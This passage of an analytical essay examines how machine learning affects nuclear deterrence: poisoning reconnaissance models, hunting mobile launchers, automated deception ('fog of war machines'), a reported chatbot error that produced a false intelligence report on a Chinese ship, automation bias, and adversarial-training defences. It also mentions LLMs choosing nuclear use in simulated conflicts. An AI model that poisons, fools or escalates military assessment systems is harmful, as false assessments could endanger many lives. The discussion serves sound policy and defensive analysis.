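He answers that national security justifies the risk if planners choose military targets carefully and design the poison to act only in narrow circumstances.

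That answer assumes more control than the experiments suggest an attacker would have. Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals caused errors unrelated to the planted answer. In one model, accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10. An attacker also could not easily find out what the poison was doing. The Allies could read German messages to see whether Fortitude was working, but a poisoned model might sit unused for years, or its owner might copy it into a system the attacker did not mean to affect.

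A reconnaissance model could end up helping to judge whether an attack is coming. Conti lists a greater risk of "operational miscalculation" by the enemy as a benefit of poisoning. That may make sense against a targeting system in a conventional war, but in any system that informs a nuclear state's warning, the miscalculation could be a false alarm, and the poisoner would be one of the most likely targets of the response.

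## Does machine learning favour those who search for nuclear forces or those who hide them?

A second-strike force deters an attack only if the attacker cannot find and destroy nearly all of it first. Two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making such an attack more feasible. ("Counterforce" means striking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) Missiles in fixed silos were the first to become vulnerable. Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent today.

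That change came mostly from better guidance and had little to do with machine learning. But mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding, and machine learning could help to find them.

### More sensors and learned habits

Mobile launchers used to be extremely hard to find. Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. Allied aircraft flew about 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites in western Iraq, but the Atlantic Council (2017) describes their success against the launchers as minimal.

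Searchers now have many more ways to look. Paul Bracken, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), contrasts the occasional satellite pass of the Cold War with "high touch" reconnaissance, in which drones, satellites, tracked phones, hacked computers and informers repeatedly detect the same launcher. He thinks that no single sensor would be enough and that AI would have to combine their data. The gain could be large. If each of five sensors has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a launcher, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 92 per cent.

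A model could also learn a force's habits. Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes how the United States has hunted Soviet submarines and probably hunts mobile missiles today. It watches them in peacetime to learn their usual routes, patrol areas and communication times, puts sensors at points they have to pass, and practises following them. Software trained on years of such data might narrow the search from a whole province to a few dozen likely hiding places. But crews may have orders to go somewhere quite different in a war.

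Submarines are harder to find than launchers, but a state has few of them. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to track only that one. Press points out that at times during the Cold War the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, often without the Soviet Union knowing. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough could turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones without any sign that this had happened.

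Gottemoeller (2021) similarly warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and large-scale data analysis may leave states unable to guarantee a response to a first strike. In the Modern War Institute's *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, James Johnson expects AI to make hunting mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before". The blogger pimpale goes further in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suggesting that AI could speed up the research behind new sensors, guidance and missile defences. That is plausible, but AI could also help engineers find better ways to hide nuclear forces.

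DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes growing American military spending on secret research into using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The spending shows that the Pentagon wants this capability, but it is poor evidence of how well the Pentagon can track launchers that move, unlike the fixed sites in the Missouri experiment.

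### What Chinese researchers fear

In November 2026 Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. The researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make nuclear decisions from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This forecast does not mean that Chinese leaders would have only 90 seconds to respond.

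Ninety seconds seems much too short as a forecast of how quickly the United States would respond to an attack, because software cannot make a warhead rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. An American president planning a first strike would be under less pressure, because the attacker chooses when to start.

Speed would matter more for hitting a launcher that is on the move. Suppose a satellite spots one driving at 40 kilometres an hour, and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the decision also takes 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the area shrinks to about 1,400 square kilometres, which is still far too large for one warhead. (Launchers that have to keep to roads would have fewer places to go.)

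The attacker would therefore have to keep tracking the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight. Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on external guidance signals, partly because an enemy might corrupt those signals. Conventional missiles or drones that accept new coordinates would work better, as would weapons fired from much closer.

The review is good evidence that Chinese specialists are worried, but much weaker evidence that their worry is justified. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers may also have reasons to play up a foreign threat, as their American counterparts did during the missile gap.

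Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, and Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, says that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. Bracken suggested in 2020 that an expected doubling might reflect Beijing's understanding of how good AI-directed searching had become. But Zhang finds an older pattern in Chinese sources, in which the size and shape of the force depend on whom the leaders see as their main adversary.

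These explanations are compatible, since if China sees the United States as its main adversary, it has to worry about American sensors. But fear of being found cannot be the only explanation, because China has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, where anyone with commercial satellite images can find them.

### Why more data may not be enough

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI may help hiders more than seekers. His 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin (2025) reviews in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, quotes an American general's 1996 prediction that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. That period has ended, and the prediction has not come true. Geist blames limits that apply to any computer, not just the immature technology of the time.

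Software cannot determine from unreliable data alone which parts to trust. Suppose three reports place a launcher in one valley and a fourth places it in another. If the sources are honest and independent, the launcher is probably in the first valley. If the enemy controls the first three sources, it is probably in the second. The reports fit both explanations, and a hundred more from the same sources would not show which is right. The searcher needs a theory, drawn from outside these reports, of who might be lying.

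The searcher can still guard against deception by sending a drone to look or by checking which sources have been right before. But a drone's pictures can also mislead, and an enemy can let its false sources tell the truth for years, as Britain did with the German agents it controlled.

The other limit is computing time. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical launchers, then photographs them again after they have moved. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the launchers in one picture with those in the other. A third picture raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion, and a fourth to about 48 quintillion (48 followed by 18 zeros). A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 1,500 years to check them all.

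Good algorithms avoid checking most of these combinations, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. Extra data therefore rules out wrong answers but can also make the right answer much harder to compute. Geist argues that in the hardest cases the computing power needed for exact sensor fusion grows faster than anyone can supply it. Geist and Blumenthal add that existing systems for tracking many targets with many sensors work fairly well when there is little noise or clutter but get worse quickly when there is more.

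### Fog of war machines

The hider also has the advantage of knowing where its own launchers are. It can photograph them with its own satellites, run detectors on the pictures, and keep changing the nets, routes and decoys until the detectors fail. The searcher has to build its detectors from incomplete and possibly faked examples, and may never learn which of its answers were wrong.

Geist and Blumenthal think that software could do much of this work. Their "fog of war machine" would plan deception automatically. It would start with a detailed model of the hider's forces and propose arrangements of real launchers, decoys and false radio traffic. It would then test each arrangement on a simulation of the enemy's sensors and fusion software, and keep the ones that confused the simulation most. It could also add traces typical of forgeries to genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy never got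 a clean set of real examples for learning to tell real traffic from fake.

Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, lists further methods of deception, including forged images, imitated signals and objects shaped to fool classifiers (the adversarial examples described earlier). These would usually be used for ambiguity-increasing deception, which Geist calls "engineered multistability".

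A state hiding 100 launchers has an easier goal than Fortitude's, because it only has to keep the enemy from being sure where they all are. But a fog of war machine is still a proposal, and no test of a complete one has been made public. Its operators would also probably lack the feedback that Ultra gave the Allies.

### How well does Geist's argument hold up?

Lin largely agrees with Geist but raises two caveats. The first is that the proofs about computing time concern the worst cases, which may never arise in practice. In the photograph example, if the launchers are 50 kilometres apart and the pictures are taken ten minutes apart, each launcher can match only one launcher in the next picture, which leaves one combination instead of 48 quintillion.

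However, the hider has some control over how hard the problem is. It can bunch its launchers together, drive them into a tunnel with decoys and send everything out by different exits. A searcher who expects only ordinary cases is assuming that the enemy will not try this, or cannot do it well.

Lin's other caveat is that an approximate answer may be good enough and much quicker to compute. Some algorithms guarantee, for instance, an answer at least half as good as the best possible one. That could be very useful in an ordinary war, where destroying half of an enemy's tanks may win the battle. But in a disarming strike, an algorithm guaranteed to find only 50 of 100 launchers would be nearly worthless. Approximate methods often do much better than their guarantees, but a president who relied on that would risk losing cities to any launchers the algorithm missed.

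Press is more sceptical of the hider's advantage. He accepts that enemies could fool early AI algorithms, but he expects algorithms to improve as they learn from more data on how launchers and submarines look and move. He adds that even people who doubt AI's value to searchers concede that the operators of nuclear forces will be less confident that their forces would survive.

The history of Soviet submarines also counts against Geist on this point. The Soviet navy knew its own submarines well, but it did not know how well the Americans could hear them. A hider can test its concealment only against detectors that it owns or can imagine. If the searcher is using a signal the hider has not thought of, such as an unusual pattern in the movements of supply trucks, those tests will wrongly reassure the hider.

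Geist makes a strong case that nobody should expect perfect knowledge of an enemy's forces. The case that hiders will win in general is weaker, because a searcher can do a great deal of damage with imperfect knowledge. How much that matters depends on how many launchers the attacker can tolerate missing.

### Destroying 100 launchers

A disarming strike has to succeed against nearly every weapon. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. That is already demanding, since it could require a 98 per cent chance of finding the launcher, a 98 per cent chance of still knowing its position when the attacker's weapon arrives, and a 99 per cent chance that the weapon destroys it.

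On average, five launchers would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is:

0.95 × 0.95 × ... (100 times) = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, one launcher survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.3 per cent chance against each.

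The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same factor can affect many launchers at once. An attacker that has broken the radio code every crew uses may find all the launchers, but it may find none if the crews have nets that defeat its radar. In the extreme case, the attacker's method has a 95 per cent chance of working on every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of working on none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now 95 per cent, and in the remaining cases all 100 survive and can retaliate.

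| Attack on 100 launchers (illustrative) | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 95% success against each, independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% success against each, independent | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% success against each, independent | 0.1 | 90% |
| 95% success, with one shared cause deciding every outcome | 5 | 95% |
| 99% success against each, but a 1 in 10 chance that one deception saves 20 launchers | 3 | 33% |

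The last row should probably worry an attacker most. The chance of complete success falls only from 37 to 33 per cent, but in one case in ten about 21 launchers survive, rather than the one the attacker expected. Tests against the attacker's own vehicles would not reveal this risk if the testers had not thought of the deception.

Missile defences would help the attacker. If each surviving launcher fired one single-warhead missile and defences stopped 80 per cent of them, an attack with 95 per cent success would have the same 37 per cent chance of avoiding any retaliation as one with 99 per cent success and no defences. In both cases, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one nuclear warhead got through. Because defences can make up for a less successful attack, Press looks at accuracy, sensors and defences together.

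Smaller forces are much more vulnerable. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers has a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. Bracken thinks Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to appreciate the threat to their small forces.

### What decoys do to the sums

Now suppose the state adds 300 decoys to its 100 launchers, and the attacker has 200 weapons. If the attacker cannot tell decoys from launchers, it can hit only half of the 400 targets, so about 50 real launchers will survive even if every weapon works.

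A classifier would help the attacker a lot. If it correctly identifies 95 per cent of the real launchers and misclassifies 10 per cent of the decoys as real, the attacker has 95 launchers and 30 decoys to aim at, well within its supply of weapons. But the other five launchers escape attack because the classifier labels them as decoys. If the weapons destroy 95 per cent of the launchers they are aimed at, about ten survive in all, and the chance of destroying every launcher drops to about 1 in 28,500.

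The attacker could set the classifier to dismiss fewer objects as decoys. If it then caught nearly every launcher but also flagged 60 per cent of the decoys, there would be about 280 targets, more than the attacker has weapons for. Decoys therefore force an attacker to choose between running out of weapons and missing real launchers. Better software eases this trade-off but does not remove it.

Silos can work the same way. China has probably loaded only some of its 320 or so, and an attacker that did not know which ones held missiles would have to aim at all of them. Two warheads for each silo would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. A searcher would want a model that could identify the loaded silos from years of truck movements and guard patrols. China could respond by sending the same trucks to the empty ones.

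### Would better hiding make nuclear war less likely?

Many nuclear strategists think it is safer if both sides' weapons can survive an attack. Lieber told Inside Science that the field has a saying, "Killing people is good, killing weapons is bad". It means that threatening cities can keep the peace, while threatening weapons gives the other side a reason to build more. On this view, Geist's theory is good news. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarises the theory as the possibility that AI acts as a fog of war machine and so allows nuclear deterrence to hold.

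Geist himself is less optimistic. He and Blumenthal foresee a "deception-dominant world" in which countries can no longer judge the balance between attack and defence. A state that knows it is being deceived, but not about what, may assume the worst. Even honest attempts to build trust could fail, because an inspector who sees 50 launchers cannot rule out another 50 elsewhere. Geist and Blumenthal expect this "more jittery world" to bring more vigilance, more spending and more exhausted crews.

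Lonergan also points out that good information can support deterrence, since wars often begin with a misjudgement of the other side's strength or intentions. But a government can use the same sensors to reassure itself that its rival is not preparing to attack and to locate targets if it decides to attack first.

Arsenals could grow whether machine learning favours searching or hiding. If searching works, a state may build more launchers so that some are more likely to survive an attack. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there are 100, and a 13 per cent chance if there are 200. If hiding works, each side may build more because it cannot count what the other has. According to Noude, The New York Times found that fear of American AI could make China less open to limits on its arsenal. Lieber and Press oppose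 further cuts because a treaty that reduces only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets to destroy, while the conventional weapons that could destroy them keep improving.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on how much risk an attacker will accept. Press describes optimists who think that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities would deter almost anyone, and pessimists who think that deterrence also has to work on a desperate leader in the middle of a war. The optimists would find an attacker's 0.6 per cent chance of complete success, or even 37 per cent, quite reassuring. A pessimist would worry about a leader who expected to be attacked anyway and would rather face five surviving launchers than 100.

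Press proposes having several kinds of weapon that an enemy would have to defeat in different ways, including both mobile launchers and hardened silos. This makes it less likely that one breakthrough will expose the whole arsenal, and hunting the mobile launchers might take long enough to give warning of the rest of the attack. It may also calm the defenders, who would not have to assume the worst about every ambiguous sign.

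That benefit depends on what the defenders believe. China's mobile missiles may be quite safe from American AI today. But if China's leaders came to share their researchers' fears, they would have a reason to launch on warning, even if the software could not find the launchers.

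## How could a false or manipulated assessment lead to nuclear escalation?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One nuclear power came close to using force against another's ship, although the planned operation did not involve nuclear weapons.

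### The Chinese ship

An analyst at US Special Operations Command was looking at intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered the intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

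The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to the extracts from CNN's report in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four of CNN's unnamed sources described the plan, two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

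As far as anyone has reported, this was an error and nobody tried to deceive the chatbot. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The account therefore rests on four people whose motives are unknown.

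One of them said the report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China was furious, but neither side fired a shot, and the mistake did not involve AI. Still, an armed boarding during a war is more dangerous than an inspection both governments agreed to.

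The formatting may have mattered as much as the error. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar layout made the finding look like a conventional intelligence product. A tidy report used to be weak evidence that someone had spent hours on it, but a chatbot can now produce one in seconds. Shanahan made a similar warning in 2025, writing that AI might give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

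It would be useful to know why officials took the closer look, because unless a rule required it, in which case the system worked, though late, the next false report may get through. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military had no joint guidelines for catching them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office in charge of overseeing responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

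### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight using instruments that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

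Staff at a warning centre could overlook an attack that the software missed, or believe in one that it falsely reported.

Automation can also mislead trained professionals. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that airline pilots in a simulator sometimes "remembered" signs of a fault that had never appeared, because the automation had led them to expect those signs. Asking an officer afterwards whether the other sensors agreed may therefore be a poor check. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

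In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output. Those who saw accurate LLM advice scored 85 per cent on a set of diagnostic cases, while those who saw LLM advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73 per cent.

The largest study in a military setting is by Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The survey took place before current LLMs were widely used, so many more people may now have the small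 amount of knowledge that went with too much trust.

Experiments have also tested several remedies, with uneven results:

- **Being answerable for accuracy.** This reduced errors among students. Among the pilots, telling them they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt personally responsible checked more.
- **Seeing the machine fail in training.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that this made engineering students check more, although it did not remove the problem.
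- **Deciding before seeing the advice.** Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people stop and think for themselves reduced over-reliance. People disliked it.
- **A second person.** Pairs of students made as many of these errors as students working alone.
- **Teaching people about the bias.** This reduced mistaken obedience but did not help people notice what the machine had missed.
- **Explanations from the machine.** Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that these made people more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was correct.

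The result for pairs is the most worrying for nuclear procedures, which rely heavily on having a second officer present. A second officer who looks at the same screen seems to add much less than one who telephones the radar site.

None of these experiments used missile-warning crews, who train constantly, and students in a simulator have little to lose. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that militaries want their systems to work and have strong reasons to train early-warning operators out of the habit. That should help, but the radiologists still showed the habit after years of training.

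### Four ways it could go wrong

| Path | What has to happen | Existing check most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe in a false attack | A false report survives review and reaches a leader, who acts before anything contradicts it | For missiles, a second kind of sensor; for reports of preparations, an analyst who goes back to the original evidence |
| An enemy hides a real attack | The enemy conceals its preparations, and then the launch as well | Infrared satellites and radars |
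| A third party deceives one power about another | A forgery enters a trusted channel, and the accused government's denial is not believed | A direct call to that government |
| Leaders stop trusting true warnings | False alarms or exposed deceptions lower trust, and then a real attack comes | A separate sensor with a good record, and forces that can wait |

Multiple checks on an assessment add less protection if they share an input. Suppose three officials review a report and each misses one error in ten. If they work independently, only one false report in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all just read the same finished document, as many as one in ten could get through.

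### Leaders believe in a false attack

Faking a missile attack is hard because the deceiver has to make a satellite and a radar show matching missiles, or break into the software that combines their data. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 ended largely because other sensors showed no attack. A faked attack would also be exposed within about half an hour, when no warheads landed. Only a state prepared to launch on warning could mistakenly retaliate with nuclear weapons in that time.

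People can mistake something else for a missile for long enough to shoot at it. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter they had mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group's watch captain gave no order to cease fire, even after a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us". The episode lasted almost five minutes from the first report of the engagement. AI was not to blame, but five minutes is a large part of the time available in a nuclear alarm.

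A false report that an enemy is preparing to attack can lead to escalation more easily than a false report of an attack already under way. It doesn't need confirmation from a second sensor, and there is no set time by which the mistake will become clear. The situation can also escalate without a launch. Leaders may only put their forces on alert, which seems prudent, but the other side then sees real signs of preparation.

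Suppose a false report leads country A to think there is a 10 per cent chance that country B is preparing to attack, so A moves its missile launchers out of their garrisons. B had put the chance of an attack by A at 1 per cent. If B thinks launchers are eight times as likely to move when an attack is coming as when one is not, it raises its estimate to about 7.5 per cent and moves its own launchers. A sees this, makes the same assumption about launcher movements, and raises its estimate from 10 to 47 per cent.

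A's mistake is to treat the movement of B's launchers as new evidence. B would probably have moved them in response to A's alert whatever its intentions, so A should have kept its estimate at about 10 per cent. A model that uses only data on B's forces and doesn't account for A's own recent actions would make this error every time.

An assessment can also be wrong about how an enemy will react. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use AI models as one input when predicting such reactions. He imagines a model that estimates how China would respond to an American conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan: 68 per cent for conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent for no response, 10 per cent for a nuclear strike on Guam, and 2 per cent for one on Hawaii.

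Peters is right that it would be irresponsible to ignore such a model if it really did predict better than people. But nobody could find out whether it did, because there are no past cases of a nuclear power reacting to a strike like that. The true risk could as easily be 0.2 or 20 per cent as 2, and a precise figure might persuade a president that it was small. The model could also overestimate the risk. Peters mentions a King's College London study in which LLMs used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts. A model with that tendency might predict a Chinese nuclear strike where Chinese leaders would hold back, and so make striking first look more attractive.

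### An enemy hides a real attack

States have hidden preparations for war many times, and machine learning gives them new ways to do it. Hiding the attack itself is harder, because a large missile salvo produces hundreds of hot plumes that existing satellites are designed to detect. The most plausible scenario is probably one in which the attacker disguises preparations as an exercise, blinds or confuses some sensors, and relies on the defender's doubt for a few minutes.

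A victim with submarines at sea could retaliate even after a complete surprise attack. The greater danger on this path is that a leader who believes, perhaps wrongly, that the enemy's software would miss an attack might try one that would otherwise seem hopeless.

Smaller military moves are easier to hide. If a government misses the build-up to a conventional attack on its forces, it may suddenly be losing a war, with nuclear weapons as its remaining option.

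### A third party deceives one power about another

Cold War strategists called a nuclear war set off by an outsider "catalytic". *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) argues that the spread of AI has increased the threat of accidental nuclear war, but crude fakes made without AI have already been surprisingly effective.

In November 2008, while gunmen from a Pakistani militant group were attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Dawn later reported that Pakistan kept its air force on high alert for about a day. The American secretary of state telephoned the real minister, who said he had not made the call. In 2016 a website published a made-up nuclear threat against Pakistan and attributed it to a former Israeli defence minister. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan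 was a nuclear state too.

In both cases the forgery reached a senior leader directly, without passing through any analyst or sensor. A cloned voice would now make the telephone call more convincing. The 2008 scare ended because the governments could reach each other, if only through Washington, and everyone believed the denial. In a worse crisis they might not believe a denial, because a state planning an attack would also deny it.

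An outsider could also manipulate an assessment by misleading the analysts. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot drew on a cargo manifest, which a shipper writes, and on public information, which almost anyone can add to. Someone who wanted the United States and China to clash could in principle have planted false information in these sources that led to the same conclusion. The officials who checked the report would then have had more trouble catching the error, because the original documents would have supported it.

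Several things limit the risk from this path. The forger has to predict how two governments will react, and few states would gain from a nuclear war between others. A militant group, or a government hoping to draw an ally into its own war, might still take the risk. A fake order to attack would also be much less convincing if analysts checked the physical evidence and found the accused state's bombers still on the ground.

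### Leaders stop trusting true warnings

Officers who know that their software has been wrong, or that an enemy is trying to fool it, may dismiss a real warning. Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new technology at first. After some failures, they may swing to a "trust gap", in which the technology has become better than they think. He hopes they will eventually judge it accurately, but a crisis could come before then.

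Distrust of warnings does the most harm in a state that relies on launching its silo missiles before they are hit. Such a state might try to avoid depending on its leaders' trust by letting commanders fire on their own authority or by automating part of the decision. The Soviet Union similarly feared being unable to retaliate, and built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders.

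Distrust can also prevent a disaster, as it did when Petrov doubted his new satellites. An officer with a sound reason to doubt a particular sensor is a safeguard. Distrust becomes harmful when officers have been fooled so often that they discount every alarm equally. An enemy could cause this without ever producing a convincing fake.

### More time to think, or less?

Horowitz sets out the case made by supporters of AI in nuclear warning, who argue that recognizing a launch sooner could "buy back time" for leaders to reason carefully instead of making a snap judgement. Better software could also help leaders learn sooner that no attack is under way. During a false alarm, fast and reliable confirmation of this is probably the most valuable thing a warning system can provide. Tired people also make mistakes, so relying on them alone is not a safe default.

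Horowitz also sets out the opposing argument, that AI speeds up the whole war. A government that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to deliberate may adopt launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", though under human authority. That could mean faster staff work, which gives the president more time to decide, or a faster decision.

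Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the first alert comes after 4, and the launch order has to go out by minute 22 for the silo missiles to escape. That leaves 18 minutes. If checks and conference calls take 12, the leader has 6 to decide. Software that cuts the checks and calls to 8 minutes would give the leader 10. But if the leader still decides in 6, the order goes out at minute 18 instead of 22, and the leader loses four minutes in which radar data might have shown the alarm to be false.

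Software cannot shorten the wait for the radar, and an enemy can take the saved minutes back by moving its submarines closer.

Conventional war offers some evidence about how armies use the time AI saves them. In Iran, American forces used it to hit more targets, not to check each one for longer. The Decoder reported that they also bombed the school in Minab after missing a note that identified it. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. One of CNN's sources on the Chinese ship said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." But speed is more useful in targeting than in deciding whether to retaliate, because a president with a secure force gains almost nothing by ordering retaliation four minutes early.

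For now, the dispute is mostly about the future. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as defending NC3 networks against hackers. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That lowers the risk of a machine causing a false alarm in the warning centre, but it does little to prevent false reports of preparations, which start in ordinary intelligence work, as the report on the Chinese ship did.

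Horowitz concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether AI will make nuclear war more likely. He expects the answer to depend on second-strike forces, because the more confident a state is that its weapons would survive an attack, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI to save time. On that view, a state that trusts its submarines to survive can use the minutes AI saves to check a warning. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground has the strongest reason to launch sooner instead, and a false alarm would be most dangerous there.

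## What could make machine-aided warning harder to deceive?

Having time to check a warning helps only if the checks work against an adversary who is trying to defeat them. Defenders can strengthen the model, its data, the analysts who use it and the procedure that turns a report into an order. Researchers have tested defences for models the most, and the results are not very encouraging.

### Training on manipulated examples

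In adversarial training, developers make the small change to each training picture that most increases the model's error, then train the model to give the right answer for the altered picture. After many rounds, the model relies less on cues that tiny changes can alter.

The method gives only partial protection, and it makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained in this way with ordinary ones. One test used small pictures in ten categories, such as ships and aeroplanes. The most resistant model classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model. The resistant model's accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 per cent of the brightness range.

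The hardened model therefore makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. If attackers fool the ordinary model every time they alter a picture, the hardened one makes fewer mistakes overall only when they alter more than about 7 per cent of all pictures. The share of altered pictures in routine satellite imagery is probably far lower. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and mistakes on altered pictures could matter more because those may be the ones showing launchers. Part of the gap comes from the two models having different designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, Bunzel found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

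Adversarial training also needs many labelled pictures, and an agency may have only a few hundred of a rare launcher. *ARMOR* describes a less demanding method for overhead cameras. During training, it pastes random patterns onto the vehicles and blacks out everything around them so that the model can't rely on the background. With fewer than 1,000 training pictures, the detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on unaltered cars. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with rival defences, and printed patterns gave similar gains. The main tests used a fixed camera above a street, which is much easier than finding launchers from orbit. Blacking out the background would also discard useful clues, such as the support vehicles around a launcher.

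### When the attacker knows the defence

Many defences that look good fail against attacks designed specifically for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks that got around thirteen published defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports similar results for defences against printed patches, with a few exceptions. One defence, SAC, trains a second network to spot patches and was easy to bypass because the attacker could fool that network too. Another, PAD, held up well. It looks for properties that patches generally share, and suppressing them also makes a patch less effective.

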